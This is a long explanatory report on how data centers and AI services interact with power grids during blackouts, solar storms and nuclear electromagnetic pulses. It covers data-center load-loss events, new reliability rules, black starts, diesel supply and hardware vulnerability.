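Vaccine design depends much less on a steady flow of data. It needs the virus's genetic sequence, which a single laboratory can publish early on, and the finished vaccine works whether or not the AI is still running. But design took little of the time in 2020. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the sequence appearing in January, and US regulators authorized it in December, after months of trials and preparation for manufacturing. AI could save more time on viruses that nobody has a good vaccine design for yet, or by speeding up trials and factories, which need staff, supplies and electricity throughout the pandemic.

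## How do power grids and AI systems depend on each other in a blackout?

Unlike a pandemic, a blackout cuts power to data centers, to the people who use AI, and to the phone and internet links between them. Grid operators also need those links to restore power, and they increasingly use software that forecasts and advises. For now, a grid can run without AI, but an AI service stops once its data center loses both grid and backup power. Data centers disturb the grid mainly through how much power they draw, regardless of what their computers are doing.

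### What AI does in the control room

Grid operators still use AI mainly for forecasting. Britain's grid operator, for example, has a model that predicts the next few hours of solar output from satellite images. Operators have also started to use language models for some of the paperwork. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test a tool called Genie, which reads reports about equipment that is out of service and picks out what the control room needs to know. Staff had been searching the reports for keywords. Operators use both kinds of tool for advice and make the decisions themselves.

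Software already handles the grid's fast actions without human input, but it mostly uses fixed formulas rather than AI. Every few seconds, a program compares supply with demand and signals power plants to raise or lower their output. Every few minutes, another program calculates the cheapest mix of plants that won't overload a line. AI acts by itself mainly at the edges of the grid, for instance in trading software that controls when a large battery charges and sells power. If that software failed, the battery would sit idle until its owner took over.

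Grid staff can also do a lot by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches themselves and restored power within about six hours. This would be harder on a grid that relies on thousands of small solar and battery sites, because crews could not drive to them all.

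A failure is more dangerous when nobody notices it. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working, and the staff did not notice for more than an hour. They missed a series of line failures, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. That software was not AI, but an AI adviser that kept giving confident wrong answers could similarly mislead operators.

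### Why supply and demand must match each second

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power plants have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Most plants use heavy spinning generators that all turn in step, producing a current that alternates 60 times a second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 times in Europe. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' spin, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, the surplus energy speeds them up. Automatic controls on the turbines correct small errors within seconds. If the frequency strays too far, plants disconnect to protect themselves, which can start a cascade.

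Voltage has to stay within limits too, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. Heavily loaded lines lower the voltage, so utilities install devices called capacitors to raise it. When a large load disappears, the lines lower the voltage less but the capacitors still raise it, so the voltage jumps.

Data centers have made it possible for a grid to suddenly lose as much demand as a big power plant supplies. Utilities have always planned for the sudden loss of a big plant, but NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that they did not plan for losing that much demand at once. It summarizes a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes the continent's grid reliability standards.

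### When data centers leave the grid together

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges into the ground, failed and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then reconnected it automatically, because most faults, such as a branch touching a wire, have cleared by then. This fault remained, so the equipment kept disconnecting and reconnecting the line, and the voltage for nearby customers dipped briefly six times.

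A typical server can run for only about 20 thousandths of a second without power, and even a well-handled fault usually lasts longer. Data centers therefore have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a large battery that takes over instantly. It can easily cover one dip, but many sites follow what NERC (2025) described as a "3 strikes you're out" rule. After three dips in about a minute, the UPS switches the load to diesel generators, where it may stay until someone switches it back. Many data centers in the area experienced the same dips and had similar settings, so about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid almost at once. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and no blackout followed.

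Data centers dropped off the grid again on 22 July 2026, and this time the grid lost two and a half times as much demand. Preliminary findings appear in slides by PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, and Dominion, the local utility. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a conductor pulled loose from its sleeve at 7:56 am, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, or about 22% of demand in Dominion's area.

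*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

If losing 3,800 MW of demand raises the frequency by 0.09 Hz, raising it by 0.5 Hz would take a loss of roughly 21,000 MW. At about that frequency rise, the eastern grid's rules allow generators to begin disconnecting. PJM (2026) reports that it serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites today and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. Even with that growth, half of them would be unlikely to disconnect together, because voltage dips are deepest near the fault. High voltage is the more immediate danger.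 It is concentrated where the data centers are, and in July it had already started to make more of them disconnect.

Each data center's fallback protected the site and kept its computers running, but the grid had to absorb the effect of all the sites using their fallbacks at once, much as Waymo's remote assistants had to in the San Francisco blackout. According to PJM, the chair of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, thinks the data centers are too sensitive and disconnect too early. He compared them to wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set them up. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary settings for those plants in 2019. Much of the problem with data centers may also come from their settings, which are cheaper to change than power lines.

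### The NERC alert and the rules that followed

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centers and other large computing sites. This is its highest level of warning, and it had used it only twice before, according to Marshall (2026), in *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven "essential actions":

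- collect detailed data on each site's equipment, protective settings, backup generation and use
- study at least once a year how close areas with such sites are to instability
- review those studies when a site grows or changes its equipment or purpose
- test sites before they go into service, if possible at full load and with a 10% change in voltage
- make sure that ordinary faults do not cut off power to these sites
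- install recorders that capture how the sites behave during disturbances
- set up direct communication with the sites, and give them instructions to prevent emergencies.

NERC called the seven actions in its alert "essential", but grid companies faced no penalty for taking none of them. They only had to answer up to 30 questions by 3 August. NERC also had no authority over the data centers, which were not on its register. The fifth action did not cover demand that customers took off the grid themselves, as happened in July 2024. NERC only asked grid companies to work with customers on their settings "where possible".

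The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Marshall that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia, and in some instances perhaps eliminated them. The largest such event so far came eleven weeks later. By then, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (2026), had already ordered NERC on 16 July to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The drafts passed their final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

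NERC's first standards cover data, studies, communication and monitoring. They do not yet set a minimum for ride-through, the size and length of disturbance that a site must withstand without leaving the grid, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. PJM has asked FERC to let it act sooner, with ride-through rules that would take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply, so a repeat of July's event will remain possible until early 2028 even if FERC agrees. PJM believes its rules would have reduced the impact in July, though nobody has tested them at that scale. Texas is further ahead. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, reports that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centers, so he has an interest in strict rules.

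### Starting a grid from nothing

If the disturbances had spread and the whole grid had shut down, operators would have needed a black start, which means restarting it without outside electricity. Most power plants can't begin by themselves, because their pumps, fans and control systems need power before the plant produces any. A restart therefore has to go in stages:

1. Operators find out what is damaged and open switches across the network, so that the first power they produce doesn't flow into every home and factory at once.
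2. A self-starting plant comes on. This is often a hydroelectric dam, which needs little more than a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates and magnetize its generator.
3. That plant energizes a line to a larger plant, which uses the power to start. A long line with almost no load on it tends to push the voltage up, and a small generator can struggle to hold it down.
4. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks. Each block slows the generators for a moment, so it can't be too large. PJM's restoration manual sets the limit at about 5% of the generating capacity already running. An island with 400 MW of plants can add only 20 MW at a time.
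5. Several of these energized islands grow separately. To join two of them, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing, then close the switch between them. If they get it wrong, the shock can damage equipment or black out both islands.

During a black start, the process of restarting a grid after a total blackout, a failure at any stage can send operators back to the beginning. People make most of the decisions, often by phone, and few of them have done a real black start because they are so rare. AI might help by suggesting the next safe step, but it would have very few real cases to learn from. Operators would also need a copy of the AI that runs inside the control center, because the internet may be down.

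### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal had to do this after their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. AI did not cause the blackout. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, a panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that reduced their output or disconnected. Rising voltage caused more generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The second wave in Virginia followed a similar pattern, except that customers were disconnecting rather than power plants.

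Spain got help from its neighbors through a line from France, which was live again after 11 minutes, and a link from Morocco, which was live after half an hour. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also began their own black starts within the first hour. Portugal's only neighbor was Spain. It had two plants equipped for a black start, and the first attempts at both failed. One succeeded at 4:11 pm and the other at 5:26 pm, almost five hours after the collapse. Power from a Spanish line reached Portugal at 6:36 pm and sped up the recovery. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 12:22 am, after nearly 12 hours, and Spain restored its own at about 4 am, after more than 15.

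Most data centers in Spain and Portugal kept running on generators, but many of their users could not reach them. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries for a few hours at most, and home routers have none. Cloudflare, a network company, recorded an immediate drop in internet traffic of about 50% in Portugal and 60% in Spain compared with the previous week. Within five hours, traffic was down about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain. Some of the drop came from people who had no working computer, so these figures overstate how much of the network had failed. But in a long blackout, a hospital or a household could lose access to AI well before any data center runs out of fuel.

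Grid operators rely less on the public networks. European rules require them to have voice links with at least 24 hours of backup power. The restoration used about 15 of those hours, which left a reasonable margin, but a few more failed starts could have used it up.

### Which loads to reconnect first

Restoration plans usually send power to other power plants first, including the cooling systems of nuclear plants. Control centers, telecommunications and gas compressors also rank high, followed by hospitals and waterworks. Data centers have traditionally had no priority because they have their own generators. That makes sense for the first few hours, but less so on the third day if the generators are running out of fuel and hospitals or grid operators depend on software that runs in those data centers.

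Data centers are hard to move up the restoration order because of their size. Under the 5% limit, reconnecting a 100 MW data center in one step would take 2,000 MW of running plants, far more than an early island has. Training also makes a site's demand swing as thousands of chips start and stop together, and Marshall cites a warning from scientists at Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI that such swings can damage grid equipment. A 50 MW swing would hardly matter to PJM, but it is an eighth of the output of a 400 MW island. But a data center can switch its servers on in steps and then hold its demand steady, which an operator could find more useful than a neighborhood where every heater and refrigerator comes on at once.

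The best order for restoring power is probably telecommunications first, then the part of each data center that runs essential services, and AI training last, because users would not notice if a training run paused for a week. To follow this order, the grid operator has to know what each data center is used for. In its alert, NERC asks companies to record what share of a site is for training, ordinary computing or cryptocurrency. This helps, but NERC does not ask which hospitals depend on the site, and the data center's owner may not know. A hospital's AI may also run in another country that still has power, in which case reconnecting a nearby data center would not help the hospital.

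During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities that were supplying power plants, because the owners had not registered them as critical. The plants then ran short of gas, which made the electricity shortage worse. If control rooms come to depend on AI in commercial data centers, cutting power to those data centers could worsen a shortage in a similar way. Grid companies can avoid this by running the software they need on their own premises.

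Current policy is moving towards disconnecting data centers earlier. In October 2025, PJM was considering a rule to cut off large new data centers in an emergency before it ordered rolling blackouts, according to Energy Central's *PJM tries to ease threats to grid from supersize data centers*. This would spare households, and a data center with a full tank of backup fuel can keep running for a while. But disconnecting it early would use up fuel the site would need if the blackout came anyway.

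### How long the diesel lasts

Davis (2024), in *Why didn't data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?*, reports that most data centers store enough diesel for at least 12 hours at full load, and that more cautious operators store several days' worth. Most data centers run well below full load, so the fuel lasts longer. At half load, a 12-hour supply lasts about a day, which would have been enough for the Iberian blackout.

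After that, a site depends on deliveries. If trucks replace a fraction r of the fuel as the generators burn it, then:

Run time = hours of fuel in the tank ÷ (1 − r)

Without deliveries, a site with 24 hours of fuel at its actual load would last 48 hours if it doubled the size of its tank. Deliveries that covered half of the fuel it burns would have the same effect, and deliveries that covered 90% would keep it running for ten days. If deliveries covered half and the site also switched off half of its load, they would match what it burns, and it could run for as long as they continued. Davis recommends planning for this, and notes that few operators do so yet.

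A wide blackout makes fuel deliveries unreliable for everyone at once. A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a data center drawing 100 MW needs 27,000 liters an hour, or a full tanker truck roughly every 75 minutes. The two main clusters in northern Virginia have a combined maximum demand of about 6,400 MW, according to Wharton's slides. Running them entirely on diesel would take about 50 tankers an hour, or around 7% of normal US consumption of diesel and heating oil. No local supplier could deliver that much, even with clear roads, so larger tanks would only delay when the data centers ran out.

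They would also compete with hospitals, water pumps, phone networks and fire engines for the same fuel. Filling stations and fuel depots need electricity to pump fuel, and Davis warns that there may be too few tankers. A contract for priority delivery does little good if the supplier has promised the same truck to several customers. Fuel on site may not be enough either. After Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in 2012, staff and customers of one data center carried diesel up 17 floors in buckets because the basement pumps were under water.

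Based on these figures, most large sites could probably keep running through a blackout of a day or so. Few sites in a big cluster could last a week at normal load unless they received a large share of the region's fuel. Blackouts that long are rare, but a severe solar storm or another disaster could cause one by destroying large transformers.

### Data centers as a help to the grid

The same generators and batteries could make a blackout less likely. When the grid is short of power, a data center that switches to its own supply frees electricity for other customers, as long as it switches gradually and when the grid operator asks. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Department of Energy authorized grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers for this purpose. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*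 that several operators have proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own generating capacity.

Data centers can also cut their demand without burning diesel. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The cluster was tiny compared with a commercial site, but the method should also work at larger sites where much of the work can wait. It works less well where most of the load comes from people waiting for an answer, and the number of these users may rise in an emergency.

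Batteries could help restart the grid. In 2017, a utility in California's Imperial Valley used a large battery to start a gas turbine without help from the grid. A typical data centre's uninterruptible power supply could not do this, because it holds only enough energy for a few minutes and cannot send power outside the building. The data centre would need bigger batteries, different electronics and an agreement with the grid operator. The largest technology companies have pledged to supply their own power for AI, but that power often comes from gas, and a gas-fired site can fail when its pipelines fail, as power plants in Texas did.

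How much data centers can help a grid also depends on how long the emergency lasts. A data center that runs its generators for two days may prevent a blackout, but if the grid fails on the third day, its fuel tanks will be nearly empty when the blackout starts.

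## What would a solar storm or a nuclear electromagnetic pulse do to AI hardware?

Blackouts last longest when they involve broken equipment that takes months to replace, such as the large transformers that change electricity from one voltage to another. A solar storm or a nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) could damage many transformers at once by driving currents through power lines. In a solar storm, a cloud of charged particles and magnetic field from the sun disturbs Earth's magnetic field. An EMP comes from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. A solar storm threatens a data center's power supply but has little effect on its chips. An EMP can also damage electronics, mostly through the cables attached to them.

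### How a solar storm heats a transformer

When Earth's magnetic field changes, it produces an electric field in the ground, which acts on any long conductor. If a power line runs in the same direction as the field, then:

Voltage = electric field × length of the line

An electric field of 5 volts per kilometer (V/km) produces 500 volts along a 100 km power line. If the line, its transformers and their ground connections have a combined resistance of 5 ohms, this voltage drives a current of 100 amperes. The field changes over seconds to minutes, much more slowly than a grid's alternating current, so this geomagnetically induced current is nearly direct current. The same field produces only 0.0015 volts across a 30 cm circuit board, far too little to harm a chip.

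A transformer passes power between coils of wire through an iron core, and the core's magnetism reverses with every cycle of the alternating current. Direct current shifts the magnetism in one direction, so for part of each cycle the iron saturates and can hardly be magnetized any further. The magnetic field then spreads into the surrounding coils and steel and heats them. The transformer also draws extra current, which lowers the grid's voltage. It adds distortions called harmonics to the normally smooth current.

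The heat can ruin a transformer's insulation, and the transformer then has to be replaced. Low voltage and harmonics can instead shut down the grid within minutes and leave most of the equipment undamaged. A quick collapse may be the better outcome. Oughton, Thomson and Gaunt (2017), in *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*, note that it could protect transformers from damage and let operators reconnect the grid sooner.

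The example above is a fairly mild case. The 100 amperes split between three sets of windings, about 33 amperes each. NERC's rules require owners to check a transformer for overheating if it would carry 75 amperes or more per set in a benchmark storm.

### From 1859 to 2025

The strongest solar storm on record, the Carrington Event of September 1859, made telegraph equipment spark and set some offices on fire. In March 1989, a weaker storm collapsed Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left more than six million people without power for about nine hours. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of repairs at only $13.2 million. But storms can also destroy transformers. Davis reports that a 2003 storm permanently damaged more than a dozen in South Africa.

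The storm of May 2024 was the strongest since 1989 by one common measure. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) cites a statistical analysis that rates its magnitude as a 1-in-12.5-year event and its duration as a 1-in-41-year event. Davis looked for disruption at data centers from this storm and a weaker one that October, found none, and credits preparation by grid companies, data centers' own backup power and some luck. A data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can also filter out harmonics, but only up to a limit. The 1859 storm was two to four times as intense as anything in 2024, so the lack of disruption in 2024 is weak evidence of how data centers would cope with a storm of that size.

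Particles from the sun can hit a chip and change a stored 1 to a 0. An eruption on 11 November 2025 caused the largest burst of radiation at ground level in almost 20 years and raised the radiation on one transatlantic flight by 43%, according to *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* (Lee, 2026). The atmosphere stops most solar particles, and servers automatically correct most single errors in memory, so a data center would probably see more errors than usual but little broken hardware.

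ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026), a report led by the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 at anywhere from under 2% to about 12% over the next decade, equivalent to one storm every 500 years or one every 80. A US Geological Survey scientist called such storms "100-year-type events" (USGS, 2025), which implies about 10% a decade. Estimates vary widely partly because detailed measurements cover so little time. Oughton and colleagues, for example, use a catalog of storms covering 39 years to estimate the worst storm in 250 years.

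### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Oughton and colleagues published the final version of their study in September 2026. They estimated the strongest electric field each part of the United States would experience in storms of different severity, then calculated the resulting currents in a model of 10,464 substations. They gave each substation a probability of failing that rises with the current and the age of its transformers, and counted the people and businesses nearby. In a 1-in-250-year storm, about 5.1 million people would lose power and the economy would lose $1.81 billion a day, according to Eos and Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). Earlier drafts had estimated around six million people and more than $2 billion a day.

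The study gives a 95% confidence interval of $1.65–1.96 billion, but this covers only uncertainty in the model's inputs. The correlation between modeled currents and those measured in the Tennessee Valley in May 2024 was 0.70 at the best location and 0.02 at the worst. The model also leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failures, which could make the true loss much larger. The loss could also be smaller than estimated, because the model assumes that every location experiences its worst field at the same moment and omits backup power and operators' efforts to reroute electricity.

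Earlier studies give far higher figures. In 2017, Oughton, Thomson and Gaunt estimated US losses of $6.2–41.5 billion a day, assuming blackouts that affected 8% to 66% of the population, compared with about 1.5% (5.1 million people) in the later study. Both studies imply a loss of roughly $200–350 a day for each person without power, so their totals differ mainly because of how many people lose power.

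The estimates in trillions also assume long repairs. ITU cites a 2013 Lloyd's of London assessment of $0.6–2.6 trillion for North America. Another study estimated a worldwide loss of $2.4–3.4 trillion if the worst-hit areas lost 10% of their electricity and transformers took a year to replace. At $1.81 billion a day, losses would total about $25 billion over two weeks. Over a year they would reach about $660 billion, which is within Lloyd's range. Oughton told CNN that outages could last hours, days or weeks, depending on the damage and the resources available.

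Some of the gap also comes from how economists count losses. For a set of storm scenarios, Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) estimated $0.5–2.7 trillion in global supply-chain disruption and $140–613 billion in lost global output over five years. The second figure is lower because it allows for the economy's response.

How long repairs take depends on how many transformers the storm destroys. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that a new one took 5 to 16 months to arrive, and Davis gives 12 to 18 months as normal. Only a handful of companies make them, so a large order would mean a long queue. If factories could supply ten extra transformers a month, the last of 20 replacements would leave the factory after two months, and the last of 300 after two and a half years. With fifteen times as many losses, the total wait, added up across all the transformers, would be about 225 times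 as long. This is why a modest change in the assumed damage can raise the estimated cost from billions of dollars to trillions.

### The risk to data centers in Virginia

During a storm, the electric field is stronger over rock that conducts electricity poorly. The USGS found that a storm like the one in 1859 would affect the eastern and midwestern United States most. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and Kelbert, 2026) reports that past damage and disruption were also concentrated there. Northern Virginia and its data centers are in this region.

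*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) adapts Oughton and colleagues' model to Virginia. The state has both the highest and the lowest expected electric fields of any sites surveyed in the northeastern United States, because the Appalachians are made of electrically resistant rock and the coastal plain is not. The paper estimates that a 250-year storm would cut off up to 535,000 people, about 6% of the state's population, and cost $231 million a day. On those figures, most of the state's data centers would keep their grid connection unless the voltage collapsed, which the model does not cover.

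Data centers could also make a solar storm harder for grid operators to manage. If the storm causes more harmonics than a data center's UPS can filter, the site switches to backup power. Many sites could switch at once, as they did after an ordinary fault in July 2026. Losing some demand could help at first, because a storm tends to lower the voltage, but operators would have little control over how much demand they lost or when.

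### Subsea cables, satellites and clocks

As in the Iberian blackout, a storm could cut users off from data centers that still have power. In *Solar Superstorms* (2021), the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued that a severe storm could disable many of the long undersea cables that carry internet traffic. A storm does not affect the light that carries data through the cables' glass fibers, but it could damage the repeaters that amplify this light every 50 to 150 km. A metal conductor brings the repeaters electricity from the shore. They run on about one ampere, while a storm can drive 100 amperes or more through power lines. If a storm damaged repeaters in many cables at once, the world's few repair ships could take a long time to fix them all.

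Castellanos and colleagues at Google disagreed in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables* (2022). They measured how the supply voltage of four ocean cables changed while the sun was active, extrapolated to a much stronger storm, and concluded that even a repeat of 1859 would not damage long cables. The conclusion depends on that extrapolation, and Google has an interest in it because it owns cables, but the physics supports it. A cable's conductor has a resistance of very roughly 1 ohm per kilometer, about 20 times that of the power line in the earlier example. A field of 5 V/km could therefore drive about 5 amperes through the cable, compared with 100 through the power line, and equipment on shore adjusts the voltage to hold the current steady. In March 1989, the voltage on one transatlantic cable changed by about 700 volts, which is only about 0.1 V/km over its whole length, and the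 cable kept working. Widespread damage to repeaters therefore seems unlikely, although the stations on shore still need electricity.

Satellites are more exposed. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* warns that satellite navigation and communications could be degraded or lost for several days. This would mainly affect AI that works outdoors, such as drones and self-steering tractors. Farmers in the United States had trouble with satellite navigation during the solar storm of May 2024. In ITU's scenario, driverless cars stop too. Some of them, including Waymo's, find their position mainly by comparing sensor data with a stored map, so they may be more likely to stop because they have lost their mobile connection than because they have lost satellite navigation.

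Satellites also broadcast the time. Banks use these signals to determine which transaction came first, and data centers use them to synchronize databases in different places. The largest cloud companies have their own atomic clocks as a fallback. Mobile networks often rely on simpler clocks that drift within hours or days, so in a long disruption people could lose access to AI on their phones even if the data centers' clocks stayed accurate.

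### The three phases of a nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes about 30 km or more above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) with three phases. In the first, E1, gamma rays knock electrons off air molecules, and Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which releases an intense burst of radio energy. E2 is weaker and resembles the effect of nearby lightning. In E3, the explosion pushes on Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly changing currents through long lines, as a solar storm does.

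The field strengths below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023). The higher values are the official benchmarks for testing equipment. Brouillette's *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the benchmarks are twice the currently assessed threat, to allow for uncertainty.

| Phase | Peak field, existing threats | Peak field, benchmark | Duration |
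|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 25,000 V/m | 50,000 V/m | Tens of billionths of a second |
| E2 | 50 V/m | 100 V/m | About a millionth to a hundredth of a second |
| E3 | 25–40 V/km | 50–80 V/km | Seconds to several minutes |

E1 is measured in volts per meter and E3 in volts per kilometer. The benchmark for E1 is about ten million times as strong as the 5 V/km in the solar storm example, but the pulse is extremely brief. Power lines and control cables act as antennas and carry the surge into the equipment connected to them. E1 reaches everything within line of sight of the explosion. An explosion at a height of 200 km would affect about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Most of that area would experience less than the peak field strength.

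E3 from an existing weapon would be about as strong as the highest local fields Oughton and colleagues expect in a once-in-250-years solar storm, around 32 V/km. But E3 is over in minutes, while a solar storm can last hours or days, so transformers have less time to overheat during E3.

### What tests show, and why experts disagree

The only large-scale evidence on nuclear pulses comes from tests in 1962. An American explosion over the Pacific put out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and set off burglar alarms. In Compliance Magazine's *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards* reports that three Soviet tests over Kazakhstan affected power and communications systems. Equipment then had few microchips, which generally tolerate less voltage than older components. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the evidence for the US government and found many of the sources lacking because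 the tests were so old.

The best recent public tests come from EPRI, a research institute whose members include most American electric utilities. EPRI exposed the electronic relays that protect substations to simulated pulses. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) reports that overhead lines and cables picked up higher voltages than expected, and that equipment failed at lower voltages than expected when researchers injected a surge through its connections. The equipment withstood direct exposure to the field better than expected. This suggests that cables are the main danger, but relays are built differently from servers, and there is little public data on how a modern AI server would respond.

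EPRI concluded that an EMP could black out several states but not the whole country, and that E3 was unlikely to destroy transformers on a wide scale. The EMP Commission, a group of experts that Congress set up in 2001, was far more pessimistic. Its *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017) warned that an attack could threaten the survival of most Americans because the damage to infrastructure would be widespread and long-lasting.

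The two sides made different assumptions about both the pulse and the equipment. EPRI assumed an E3 field of about 35 V/km, and *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) objected that the Commission recommended 85 V/km. The Commission based its figure on measurements from two of the Soviet tests. The energy department's later values do not settle the disagreement, because its range for existing threats includes EPRI's figure and its highest benchmark is just below the Commission's. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) also noted that relays in the Commission's tests malfunctioned at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, with some damage, compared with about 15,000 volts in EPRI's tests.

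Both sides' positions are open to question. Utilities fund EPRI and would have to pay for protection. EPRI's analysis also covers only the transmission system, and in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said nobody should conclude that it had "solved the HEMP problem" (HEMP stands for high-altitude electromagnetic pulse). The Commission lost its mandate in 2017 before finishing the work Congress had assigned.

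EPRI expects recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities have protected their substations against E1. On a grid with little protection, it found that damaged electronics could significantly slow the recovery. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, from November 2020, describes trials at 19 of the roughly 60,000 substations in the United States, with one trial finished. The evidence therefore supports a regional blackout well, but a national collapse lasting a year is much harder to establish or rule out.

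### What an EMP would reach inside a data center

Many data centers have steel frames or reinforced concrete, and their servers sit in metal cases, which gives the hardware some protection. But the buildings also have large openings for air and cables, which can let the pulse in. In EPRI's measurements of substation buildings, one with metal on all six sides performed best and protected the relays inside adequately. If a data center's building weakened the benchmark E1 field by a factor of ten, the field would fall from 50,000 V/m to 5,000 V/m. Military shielding aims for a factor of about 10,000, which would leave about 5 V/m.

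Fiber-optic links help because glass does not carry a surge, although some outdoor cables contain metal for strength. A surge is more likely to enter through the electricity supply. Surge protectors designed for lightning may not respond well to E1, because its voltage rises hundreds of times faster than lightning's. The UPS sits between the grid and the servers, so it would absorb much of any surge that got past the protectors, but it could be damaged itself. The energy department warns that harmonics from E3 can also disrupt or damage a UPS.

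Cooling and control systems are probably the weakest points. Pumps, fans and chillers depend on small electronic controllers, often with long cables to sensors or outdoor equipment. AI servers produce so much heat that they have to shut down within minutes if cooling stops. A data center could therefore be unable to use any of its chips even if none were damaged.

Even a low failure rate among controllers could stop a data center's cooling. If cooling depends on 20 controllers without backups, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all of them survive is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. Real sites have some spare equipment, which improves the odds, but an EMP hits the main units and the spares together. Baker (2017), in *EMP Knots Untied*, argues more generally that failures in a limited number of infrastructure systems can spread to many others. Baker also warns that a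 temporary malfunction at an unstaffed site can be as bad as permanent damage, because nobody is there to restart the equipment. Most data centers have some technicians, so they would be better off than unstaffed sites such as remote pipeline valves.

Repairs might take days if a controller only needs restarting, or months if hundreds of sites need the same new part. If an EMP did destroy the chips, recovery would depend on how quickly factories could make more. A data center that only lost power in a solar storm could restart soon after the power came back, and companies could meanwhile move some of its work to unaffected regions.

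### Warning time and protection

Solar storms give some warning. In ITU's scenario, a very fast eruption arrives 16 to 20 hours after it is detected. In that time, a data center can fill its fuel tanks, test its generators, save its training runs and move essential services elsewhere. But forecasters cannot tell how severe a storm will be until they know the direction of its magnetic field, and satellites between Earth and the sun usually measure that less than an hour before the storm arrives. A new satellite, SOLAR-1, recently began work, according to *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely. An EMP attack might give a few minutes' warning if someone detected the missile, and possibly none.

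Grid operators can use the warning to reduce the load on transformers or disconnect vulnerable lines, as New Zealand's did in May 2024. Verma and colleagues tested a more drastic option, cutting power to a small area for six hours during the worst of the storm. Of the three ways they compared to choose the area, only one had benefits greater than its costs in all 12 storms they modeled. It cost about $204,000 each time and avoided losses of up to $9.7 million a day. The cost is partly a guess, since the researchers assumed $25,000 for each switching operation on each line. But even if it were ten times higher, the avoided losses would exceed it within a day in the best case. Most data centers in the area could run on diesel for six hours, though they would need to leave the grid gradually.

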